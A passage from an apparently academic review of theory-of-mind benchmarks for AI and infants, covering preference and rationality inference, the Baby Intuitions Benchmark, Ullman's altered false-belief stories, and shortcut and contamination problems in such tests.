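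Fewer benchmarks cover preferences than beliefs, and even fewer cover hidden constraints. StorySim includes some preference questions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) varies costs, desires and beliefs together, but it gives the model all three and asks for the action. The restaurant study seems to be the only one of these text tests in which the model has to decide whether someone chose an option because she liked it or because the alternative was closed.

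### Inferring a preference and obeying one

A separate group of tests, usually called personalisation tests, also concerns preferences. One of them, PrefEval, in its basic form tests whether a chatbot still respects a preference many messages after the user states it. For example, if a user says he doesn't eat meat, talks about other things and later asks where to have dinner, a chatbot that recommends a steakhouse fails.

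The user has already said what he likes, so the chatbot only has to remember the statement, notice that it applies to a question about dinner, and act on it. It can fail because the conversation is long or because it tends to give popular recommendations. In the test with Alice, by contrast, nobody states a preference, and the hard part is deciding which of her choices count as evidence.

A model could be good at using known preferences but bad at inferring them from choices, or the reverse. It might remember every stated preference and still conclude that Alice loves toast after watching her eat it dry while she was ill. Or it might correctly infer that she likes Thai food, then ignore that and book the restaurant nearest the office.

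The difference between a preference and a constraint matters for assistants that learn from users' choices. Someone who always books the cheapest flight may like a bargain or may be short of money. If he is short of money and his income rises, he will want something different, but an assistant that recorded his old bookings as preferences will keep offering him the cheapest flight.

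## Rationality: how well people are expected to act

The reasoning about Tom and the bus depends on the assumption that he picks whatever suits him best. But he might take the bus out of habit, or get on it half asleep on a day when he meant to drive. If people often do things like that, an observer learns less about Tom's preferences from seeing him on the bus.

Calling Tom "rational" can mean that he acts efficiently or that he chooses consistently. He acts efficiently if he gets where he is going without wasting time or effort. He chooses consistently if his choices follow his preferences, so that he picks the same thing whenever he has the same options. He can do either without the other. For example, if he always chooses the same café but gets lost on the way, he is consistent but inefficient.

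The rationality assumption is the observer's belief that the agent does both of these things fairly well, and it can be wrong. When a language model takes a theory-of-mind test, the model is the observer, so the test depends on how rational it expects other people to be. This is separate from how rational the model itself is, just as a chess teacher can play well and still know which mistakes beginners will make.

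### How much one choice reveals

Researchers usually describe an imperfect agent with the formula

$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta\, U(a))$$

Here $U(a)$ is the utility of an action (its reward minus its cost, as with the walls in AGENT), and $\beta$ is how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

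$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(U(A) - U(B)))}$$

The table shows how often the agent picks A, in per cent.

| β | A is worth 1 unit more than B | A is worth 0.1 units more than B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 73 | 52 |
| 5 | 99 | 62 |
| Infinite | 100 | 100 |

The agent makes mistakes that lose little utility more often than mistakes that lose a lot, which seems true of people too. The value of β is meaningful only relative to a unit of utility, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every utility. In a simple grid world, the unit can be the utility lost by taking one step.

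An observer who assumes too high a β draws too confident a conclusion from a single choice. Suppose she thinks Tom is equally likely to value A one unit more than B or one unit less. Tom then picks A. If his β is 1, she should be 73 per cent sure that he prefers A, but if she assumes a β of 5, she will be 99 per cent sure. At a β of 1, Tom would have to pick A five times in a row to justify that much confidence.

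More evidence doesn't necessarily correct her. Suppose Tom picks A three times and B twice. Each choice of B cancels a choice of A, which leaves the equivalent of one choice of A, so she is again 99 per cent sure when she should be 73 per cent sure. But these five choices are about 870 times as likely if Tom's β is 1 as if it is 5. A good observer would notice how erratic Tom is and estimate his β along with his preferences.

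### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

AGENT's efficiency scenario can't test whether a model does this, because its familiarisation videos show only agents that behave sensibly. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark can. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, used simple shapes that move around a small grid, seen from above. A model watches eight familiarisation videos and then rates a test video. There are five sets of tasks, each with 1,000 pairs of test videos:

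- **Preference:** The agent keeps going to one of two objects, which is always in roughly the same place. When the objects swap places, the agent should follow the object.
- **Multi-agent:** A new agent appears in the test. The model should not expect it to share the old agent's preference.
- **Inaccessible goal:** Walls close off the object the agent prefers. It is then unsurprising if the agent goes to the other object, though it would be surprising if both were within reach.
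- **Instrumental action:** The agent uses a key to remove a barrier around an object. It should fetch the key only if the barrier is in its way.
- **Efficiency:** The agent goes around a wall to reach an object. When the wall moves or disappears, the agent should take the new shortest path.

The efficiency set also has an inefficient agent, which follows the same curved paths as the efficient one but has no wall to go around. In the test, both agents take an inefficient path. The model should rate this as more surprising for the agent that used to be efficient. A model that predicts the same efficiency for every agent will score about 50 per cent, because the two agents differ only in their history.

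Gandhi and colleagues state that the benchmark leaves out what agents perceive and believe, and that a human-like theory of mind would need both. This omission makes the inefficient agent easier to interpret. In real life, someone who walks around a wall that is no longer there may not know it is gone. Such a detour counts as inefficient in the benchmark only because that explanation is excluded.

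Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks. Two predicted the agent's next movement, one from unordered snapshots of its earlier behaviour and the other from that behaviour in order. The third predicted the next frame of the video. The networks were trained on about 22,400 episodes, all showing expected behaviour, which covered skills that the test combined in new ways. The last column of the table shows a model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022). Scores are percentages, and guessing would give 50.

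| Task | Snapshot network | Sequence network | Video network | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental: barrier not in the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 97.0 |
| Instrumental: barrier sometimes in the way | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |
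| Efficiency: old path or new shortest path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
| Efficiency: paths of equal duration | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| Efficiency: efficient or inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |

The networks were excellent at finding the shortest path but mostly failed to learn anything about the particular agent. The sequence and video networks tended to predict that the agent would go to the nearer object, whichever object it had preferred before. The snapshot network scored below chance on preference because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place. On the instrumental tasks, the networks seem to have relied on the rule that agents go straight to the object, which fails when the agent needs the key.

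### Learning how efficient an agent is

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model is an inverse planner that gives each agent its own preferences and its own β. It starts with a rough estimate of both and updates it after every video. If walls close off an object, the model removes that object from the agent's options. It rates the test video as surprising if the video greatly changes its estimate of the agent's goal or β, or if the model can't explain the movements well.

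A simplified example shows why a detour is more surprising from the efficient agent. Suppose an agent can go straight to an object or make a detour that adds two steps. The observer thinks β is either 0 or 2, with equal probability. An agent with a β of 0 makes the detour half the time, and one with a β of 2 makes it about 2 per cent of the time. After eight direct trips, the observer is almost sure that β is 2, so she gives a detour on the ninth trip a probability of about 2 per cent. After eight detours, she is almost sure that β is 0 and gives a ninth detour a probability of about 50 per cent.

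Even 50 per cent is too low for an agent that has made the detour every time. An agent choosing at random would have only a 1 in 256 chance of making eight detours out of eight, so this agent seems to be acting out of habit. A low β describes random mistakes, but the formula can't describe a mistake that someone makes every time. This limitation matters when the formula is applied to people, but not much in the benchmark, where the model's surprise score only has to be lower for one agent than for the other.

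The comparison with the networks is uneven, as it was for BIPaCK on AGENT, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built much of the necessary knowledge into their model, including the rules for walls and keys.

Later networks have narrowed the gap. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) reports that its network beat earlier results on three of the five task sets and was better at telling rational agents from irrational ones.

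### What eleven-month-olds expect

The benchmark's answers come from earlier studies of infants, but nobody had shown its videos to infants when it came out. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. They tested 26 infants on two tasks, then 58 on six (the five sets, with the inefficient agent as a separate task).

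The infants passed two of the six tasks. They looked longer when an agent went to a new object after the objects had swapped places, and when a previously efficient agent took a needlessly long path. They showed no significant sign of the expected pattern in the multi-agent, inaccessible-goal and instrumental tasks. Stojnić and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the infants had never handled a key like the one in the video, or that they mistook a rearranged grid for a different place.

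The result for the inefficient agent is harder to interpret. The infants did not look significantly longer when it took another inefficient path than when it took an efficient one, which fits the benchmark's assumption that they would expect nothing in particular from it. But their reaction also didn't differ significantly from their reaction to the efficient agent. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to be efficient in a new setting, but the data are too noisy to show whether the infants had stopped expecting efficiency from the agent or still weakly expected it. Earlier studies had found both patterns, depending on how the scene changed.

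The networks' reaction to inefficient agents is also unclear. In 2021, Gandhi and colleagues concluded that the networks expected efficiency from every agent. In 2023, Stojnić and colleagues concluded that the same three kinds of network expected it only from agents that had been efficient before. The 2021 study compared inefficient paths by two agents with different histories, whereas the 2023 study compared an efficient and an inefficient path by the same agent.

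Overall, the networks' surprise did not resemble the infants' looking times. A dummy model that was never surprised came closer to the infants (an error of 0.14) than any of the networks did (0.30 to 0.49), presumably because the infants reacted weakly to most of the tasks. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold later matched the infants more closely with a different kind of network, a video transformer, though their analysis of its errors was less encouraging. A near-perfect score on the benchmark therefore shows that a model's expectations match the designers' view of what is sensible, but not that the model reasons like an infant.

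### Predicting other people's gambles

A language model asked to predict what people will do often has no examples of their earlier behaviour, so it has to rely on a default assumption about how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured this default using choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10.

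Their standard of rationality is expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. Both options in the example, a certain $5 and a 50 per cent chance of $10, have an expected value of $5. If the chance of winning $10 rose to 55 per cent, the risky option would be worth $5.50, and someone who maximised expected value would always take it, but many people would still prefer the certain $5.

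Liu and colleagues asked five language models which gamble a person would choose in each of 9,831 problems from the choices13k dataset. At least 15 people had answered each problem. The models made their predictions with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how closely these predictions correlated with the option of higher expected value and with people's actual choices.

| Whose choices or predictions | Higher expected value | People's actual choices |
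|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, immediate answer | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, step by step | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Reasoning brought GPT-4o's predictions much closer to expected value but only somewhat closer to people's actual choices. The model apparently identified the better gamble and predicted that people would choose it.

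Part of this may result from asking models to predict a single choice. If 73 per cent of people choose A, the best guess about any one of them is A, so even a model with an exact estimate of how erratic people are would predict A every time. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by also asking the models what percentage of people would choose each gamble. The correlation between GPT-4o's step-by-step answers and expected value fell only to 0.85, and their correlation with people's choices was 0.58. The model's predictions therefore still followed expected value much more closely than people's choices did.

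The prompt may have encouraged this, because it said that the person's goal was to maximise the dollars received. In another variation, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices. The model's predictions became less rational and matched people's choices better (0.63) than its predictions for men and women of various ages did (0.53 to 0.55).

A lower β would not fully correct the predictions. If utility is simply money, the formula implies that most people choose the gamble with the higher expected value for any β above zero. But on some problems, most people choose the gamble with the lower expected value, because they tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, as buyers of lottery tickets do. With losses, the pattern is reversed.

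### Reading preferences from other people's choices

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite inference, from a choice to a preference, using a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues. People saw 47 choices between bags of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Someone who takes a bag with one black sweet over a bag with four sweets of other colours probably likes the black one a lot, but if there was only one bag, taking it is no evidence of what she likes.

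Psychologists had found that people make these inferences almost exactly as a rational model would, with a correlation of 0.98 between people's rankings and the model's. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer the chooser's tastes from her choice, assuming that she follows the β formula with β set to 1.

GPT-4o's step-by-step rankings correlated with people's at 0.97. In a harder version, in which the choices were between sets of electric shocks, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.87 and with the best rational model's at 0.74. So where people's inferences differed from the rational model's, GPT-4o's tended to differ in the same way.

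Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share people's mistaken assumption that others are rational. The two halves of the study support this unequally because they use different standards of rationality. The gambling half compares predictions with the choices of someone who always takes the better option (an infinite β), while the sweets half uses a chooser who often makes mistakes. A ranking also reveals little about the β an observer assumes, because taking one black sweet over four others is stronger evidence of a preference for it than taking it over one other, whether the chooser is careful or careless.

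### Which human standard

The study still shows a problem with benchmarks that use people as the standard. GPT-4o would score 0.97 when compared with how people interpret each other's choices, and 0.61 when compared with what people actually choose. These are different tasks, so the gap doesn't reflect the choice of standard alone. But if people expect too much rationality of each other, a model that makes the same mistake will score well on any benchmark that treats human judgements as correct.

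Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict which gambles others would choose, so nobody knows whether people would have done better than GPT-4o. People would probably have made some of the same mistake, because a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich found that people expect others to be less swayed by risk than they are.

The better standard depends on the use. An assistant explaining a colleague's behaviour may do well to interpret it as most people would. A model that forecasts how many people will join a pension scheme should match what people actually do, and human intuitions are only a rough guide to that.

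Using simulated agents keeps human error out of the answers but introduces a similar bias. The people in MMToM-QA and the pedestrians in Doering and colleagues' town mostly plan well because a program plans for them. An observer who assumes that everyone is rational will be nearly right about them, so success on these tests doesn't show that the observer could reason correctly about people who plan badly.

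### Models' own choices

Most of the related work from 2026 studies how models themselves choose, rather than how they expect others to choose. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless prompted otherwise. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that a simple four-parameter model predicts the risky choices of reasoning models almost perfectly, but those of conversational models much less well. According to Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), more advanced or larger models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

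A model's own choices could affect its predictions if it predicts others by imagining what it would do in their place, as Sarah the chimpanzee may have done. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this: when they told GPT-4o to make the choice itself, its step-by-step answers had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value, almost the same as its predictions for other people. But GPT-4o may have done the same calculation both times without imagining itself in anyone's place.

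Human-like choices are weak evidence that a model makes decisions the way people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested a treat or an upgrade as when it suggested a routine purchase. People shift in the same direction, and according to the theory the study tests, they do so because they care more about quality and less about price. Only 26 per cent of model-prompt combinations showed both changes.

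Liu and colleagues tested only models from 2024, and current models may have more accurate default expectations of how rationally people act. Newer tests of these expectations are harder to find. *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are* (Priyadarshini) reports a study in which the models overestimated people's rationality in strategic situations, where the best choice depends on what others do.

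### Forgetful and biased people

Some mistakes look irrational only to an observer who gets the person's beliefs wrong. Suppose Nadia bought milk last night, has forgotten it and is now walking to the shop for more. Given what she believes, her trip is efficient. An observer who assumes she remembers the milk will conclude that she is behaving oddly or wants something else from the shop. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark can't include a case like this because it leaves out beliefs, and the gambling problems can't because they state all the facts.

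Tests with forgetful or biased agents seem to be rare, though one for language models would be fairly easy to build. A researcher could show a model a series of gambles by someone who keeps overrating long shots, then ask what that person will choose in a new gamble. The researcher could then ask about the same new gamble after a series by someone who is careful with odds. A model that used one default for everybody would predict the same choice for both people.

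## Memorised stories and surface cues

A high score on one of these benchmarks is evidence of theory of mind only if the model couldn't have got the answers without reasoning about a mind. This is a fairly safe assumption for a four-year-old taking the Sally–Anne task, because she has probably never heard the story. But a language model has probably read it many times, along with the answer and an explanation of what psychologists use it for.

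Suppose a model answers that Sally will look in the basket. It could have arrived there without considering what she thinks.

| Route | How the model arrives at "the basket" | Stories that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Its training data contained this story, or a close copy, with the answer | Newly written ones |
| Surface cue | A regularity in the wording or structure gives the answer, for instance because the right container always comes first | Ones where the cue leads to the wrong container |
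| Object tracking | It keeps a record of where the marble was and looks up the moment when Sally left | Ones where Sally learns of the move in some other way, such as by telephone |

Writing new stories does not fully rule out memorisation, because a new story can reuse an old plot. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) compares a bottle of beer labelled "wine" to a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files". The two stories share hardly any important words, but each has a container, a wrong label and a newcomer who reads it. A model that had learned the plot from one would be able to predict how the other ends.

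Object tracking is the hardest of these to rule out, because in a simple story Sally believes the marble is wherever she last saw it. Keeping track of what Sally last saw is arguably already a crude way of attributing beliefs to her. But a model could instead track where the marble was when she left, which involves no attribution of belief and gives the wrong answer if someone phones to tell her the marble has moved.

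Direct evidence of contamination is scarce because the leading AI companies don't publish their training data. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of benchmarks that includes one on knowledge and belief. They also found that models tended to do best on the oldest theory-of-mind datasets. The models may have seen these datasets in training, but researchers have also deliberately made newer ones harder. Most evidence is therefore indirect and comes from changing a story and checking whether the model's answer changes with it.

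### The transparent bag and the man who moved the cat

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) wrote eight altered versions of Kosinski's stories about the bag of popcorn and the cat in the basket and gave them to GPT-3.5. Each alteration should remove the false belief.

In one version, the bag labelled "chocolate" is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn inside. GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95 per cent probability to Sam believing that the bag was full of chocolate. When Sam couldn't read, which makes the label useless to her, the probability was 98 per cent.

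Another alteration keeps the containers the same but changes the question to where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark moved the cat from the basket to the box himself, but GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99 per cent. It had apparently learned that people in stories like this look in the wrong place.

Ullman argued that failures on altered stories should count for more than the average score. If a machine correctly answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we suspect that it memorised the small products, even though it scored 99 per cent. The analogy holds as long as the altered story requires only the ability being tested, as 213 × 261 requires only multiplication.

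The results were a little fragile. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly when asked what Sam believed, but when asked what she was delighted to have found and loved eating, it correctly favoured popcorn by 58 to 36 per cent. An earlier version of the paper had reported an error there too, and Ullman traced the difference to an accidental double space in his prompt. A model whose answer about Sam changes because of an extra space isn't reasoning robustly about her, but this sensitivity is also a reason not to conclude much from any single item.

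Ullman declined to publish a large set of alterations, arguing that future models would train on them and improve without anyone knowing what the models had learned. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers for publishing even eight.

### When newer models did worse

Shapira and colleagues turned Ullman's examples into a small benchmark, Adv-CSFB, with up to four alterations of each of Kosinski's stories. Their title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.

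On the stories about moved objects, GPT-4 got 97.5 per cent of the original false-belief questions right. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was in plain view *on* a container instead of *in* it. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 67 and 71 per cent on those two alterations. On questions about the person who moved the object, GPT-4 scored 69 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the older model.

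A shift in the models' default answer would explain GPT-4's better results on false beliefs and worse results on the three alterations more simply than a decline in its reasoning about minds. The right answer in all three alterations is the object's current location, so a model that tends to give the old location will do badly on them and well on false beliefs. A model that tends to give the current location will do the reverse.

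Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might favour the old location. First, people rarely write down the obvious, so most stories in which someone moves an object while someone else is out are about a mistake. Second, training chatbots to be helpful may lead them to treat every detail as important, including a label that nobody can read.

They conclude that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general. That is too strict, because people fail some of these tasks too.

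### What else the altered stories test

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, asked which step GPT-4 was missing. They took fourteen stories about a transparent container with a wrong label. In one, Anna is delighted to find a container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. They then added a few words at a time, each addition stating one inference that a human reader might make unprompted, and ran every version twenty times. Guessing between the two foods would score 50 per cent.

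| What the story adds | GPT-4, per cent correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20 |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40 |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27 |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56 |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90 |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looked helped somewhat, and saying that she recognised the contents nearly solved the problem. The version in which she recognises the label differs from the contents version by only a word or two, so the extra length and the mention of a mental state can't explain most of the gain. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2025 study that similarly removed many of the errors on Ullman's stories by spelling out what the changes imply.

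This supports an objection to the whole method. An altered story tests whether the reader notices one new word, knows how transparent objects behave and can imagine the scene, as well as whether she can reason about beliefs. Failing it therefore doesn't necessarily show a lack of theory of mind, and neither does a three-year-old's failure on the Sally–Anne task. Pi and colleagues point out that the adults Strachan and colleagues tested also did relatively badly on the transparent container, and nobody concludes that those adults have no theory of mind.

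The objection has limits. Once we know that Anna recognised the ice cream, there is little left to infer about her beliefs, so the last row of the table is a rather easy test. Pi and colleagues themselves say that the step from looking to recognising is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, because it is how perception leads to belief. They conclude that the models were doing something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than what people do.

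The objection also fits some alterations much better than others. A reader needs some imagination to realise that a cat on top of a box is visible from the door, but none to realise that Mark knows where he put the cat.

### A flower on a suitcase

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, all of which are now old models. It tested Claude both with and without written reasoning. Every system got full marks on first-order Sally–Anne stories, and only Grok 3 mini made a mistake on second-order ones.

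Because Ullman's stories had been public for years, the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. The table shows the percentage of available marks and combines the five alterations on which the models did well. A model got full marks only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct.

| System | Five other alterations | Transparent container (2A) | "On" instead of "in" (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
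| Claude, with reasoning | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning helped with the stories in the first column. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it reversed itself and explained that Jake had just put the toys there. It could evidently solve the problem, but not reliably on the first attempt.

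The 2B story goes like this:

1. Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school.
2. Lin moves the flower from the chest to the top of a suitcase and goes to his swimming class.
3. Adu comes back and enters the room. He doesn't know what happened there while he was away.

The questions are where Adu will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. Claude answered that he would look on the chest, and its reasoning included the sentence "This is a classic false belief task".

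The expected answer is the suitcase, because a flower on top of a suitcase is in plain view. This is sensible but disputable. Nothing in the story indicates that Adu looks around, and if he comes in wanting the flower, he may well turn first to the chest, where he left it. He will also think the flower is on the chest until he sees it on the suitcase. A cooperative reader may take the story's last sentence, about what he doesn't know, as a hint that he is about to get something wrong.

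Ullman's version of this story included the sentence "John looks around the room", which the new version leaves out. GPT-3.5 got the story wrong even with that sentence, but newer models might not. Putting it back would easily show whether newer models can't work out what Adu sees or just don't assume that he looks. Giving the story to people would also help, because their answers might be divided.

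The 2A story has a similar problem. Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, and the reader is supposed to realise that Adu will see it through the glass.

There were only seven altered stories with two questions each, so the zeros in the last two columns come from four questions. GPT-5 is also well over a year old, and current models may do better. The pattern is still informative, because the remaining failures are on the two stories where the answer depends on what is visible from the door, and the objection about imagination is strongest for those stories.

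### False beliefs where there are none

Claude's remark about Adu suggests another explanation, that Claude recognised the plot and gave the usual ending. If so, it should also give that ending in stories with no twist, where the character knows where the object is.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reproduces scores from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that show this happening on a large scale. The study tested models on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of the ToMi stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some models.

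| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 44.5 | 70.0 | 57.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1-preview | 100 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

If only false-belief questions were counted, o1-preview would appear flawless and GPT-4o very poor, but GPT-4o is far ahead on true-belief questions. A model that always named the old location would score 100 on false beliefs and 0 on true beliefs, and several of the reasoning models were not very far from those scores.

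In the three rows for o3-mini, the average stayed the same as reasoning effort increased, but the errors shifted almost entirely from questions about false beliefs to questions about true ones. The model seems to have used the extra effort to find a mistake for the character to make. This doesn't happen with all reasoning models, since o1's score on true beliefs rose with effort.

These figures show why true-belief controls matter. Kosinski's tasks and BigToM include these controls, but many near-perfect scores on classic tests, including the Sally–Anne results for GPT-5 and Claude above, were obtained without them.

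Expecting people to be mistaken may also be harmful outside tests. An assistant that assumes people missed what happened in front of them will often explain things they already know.

### Patterns only a machine would notice

Most benchmark builders have someone check the items by reading them. A reader won't notice if the right answer is slightly longer than the wrong one in two thirds of the items, but a neural network may detect this. Soubki and Rambow (2025) call checks for such patterns "machine validation" in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*.

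In a survey of 16 studies that introduced theory-of-mind tests, nearly all included checks for problems that people can see, but fewer than half included checks for patterns that only a machine might exploit. Models beat people only in studies without the second kind of check.

Soubki and Rambow then trained three language models on four of the benchmarks and tested them on held-out questions. The models were tiny by current standards, with between 110 and 248 million parameters. They scored between 97 and 100 per cent on SimpleToM, a set of short stories about what people know and do, and between 93 and 97 per cent on BigToM. They scored only 61 per cent on Common-ToM, which comes from real conversations. On FANToM, a set of generated conversations that people join and leave, they got 66 per cent of the yes-or-no questions and 49 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right.

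Such small models are unlikely to have learned theory of mind from a few thousand examples, so SimpleToM and BigToM probably contain patterns that reveal the answers. GPT-4 may not have used those patterns. The small models learned them from the benchmark's own questions and answers, and a model tested without that training can't learn quirks peculiar to the dataset. It could still benefit from a cue that is common in stories generally. Soubki and Rambow also allow that the two benchmarks may be easier than the others. They think language models can clearly infer mental states, and that tests should measure how robustly they do it.

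A more direct method is to look for the pattern itself. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to read a sample from a benchmark and propose rules that would answer the questions without reasoning about minds. They turned each rule into a program and ran it on other questions from the same benchmark. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing (or always giving the most common answer) by at least 20 points. They also measured how well simple features, such as an answer option's length, predicted the right answer.

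Four of the eight benchmarks had shortcuts: ToMi, Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. The other four, including MMToM-QA, passed. FANToM had looked fairly safe when Soubki and Rambow's small models struggled with it, so its failure here suggests that testing with small models can miss shortcuts.

The worst case was Hi-ToM, which has questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. The rule ignores everyone except the first person named in the question, here Nathan, and gives the place where the beans were when he left the room. It was right 95 per cent of the time overall and 99 per cent of the time on questions with three or four nested beliefs.

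For a question about one person, the same rule is not really a trick, because Nathan usually thinks the beans are where they were when he left. This is why Zhong and colleagues found questions about belief more exposed to shortcuts than questions about intention. In stories of this type, an accurate record of movements answers the belief questions but does not show what anyone wants. A pass in their audit is weaker evidence than a fail because, by their estimate, language models find about 80 per cent of the simple shortcuts and miss the rest.

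ExploreToM's presence on the list is surprising, because it was designed to be difficult. It searches for stories that models get wrong, and a language model then rewrites the bare sequence of events as a natural narrative. This adversarial search keeps the test hard as models improve, and GPT-4o got only 62 to 67 per cent of one sample right. But stories that today's models get wrong can still share a regularity with the rest of the set. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, found the answers to its yes-or-no questions so unbalanced that they left those questions out of their training data.

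### Training for the test

If a model trained on one theory-of-mind benchmark improves on a different one, it has probably learned something more general than the first benchmark's quirks. Researchers have tested for this kind of transfer with two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to reproduce the right answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, it writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards it when the answer is right.

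Lu and colleagues trained versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 on 3,200 questions from ExploreToM and a generator of Hi-ToM stories. The smallest version, with half a billion parameters, improved from 24 to 86 per cent on questions with four nested beliefs, which were not in its training data. GPT-4o scored 46 per cent on the same questions.

The reasoning did not improve along with the scores. After reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses were 88 per cent shorter, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41 to 79 per cent. The smallest models often just repeated the final answer. The 7-billion-parameter models still wrote coherent accounts of who knew what, but supervised fine-tuning, which does not require reasoning, scored about as well.

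Lu and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks may not require explicit, human-like reasoning. A short response doesn't prove that a model isn't reasoning, because some of the reasoning may happen internally, as it does when people answer at once. But the next study gives a better reason for suspicion.

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Hi-ToM questions with one, two and three nested beliefs. The table shows the model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning in both cases.

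| Nested beliefs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| 2 | 48.3 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 86.7 |
| 4 | 34.2 | 94.2 |

Before training, the model was less accurate on questions with more nested beliefs, roughly as people are. After training, it was more accurate on these questions, and did best on the kind it had never practised. A model that had learned Zhong and colleagues' rule would show this pattern, because the rule is almost perfect for three or four nested beliefs and less reliable for one or two. Working through the beliefs one at a time would not produce it.

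The next table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model performed on one benchmark after researchers trained it on others. ToMATO is a set of conversations, and OpenToM consists of longer stories modelled on the Sally–Anne task. Ranges in the last column cover different training methods or combinations of training data.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
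| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM, ExploreToM | ToMi | 54.7 | 74.0–80.9 |
| Sarangi and Salam | Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM (seven combinations) | OpenToM | 59.2 | 56.9–61.8 |
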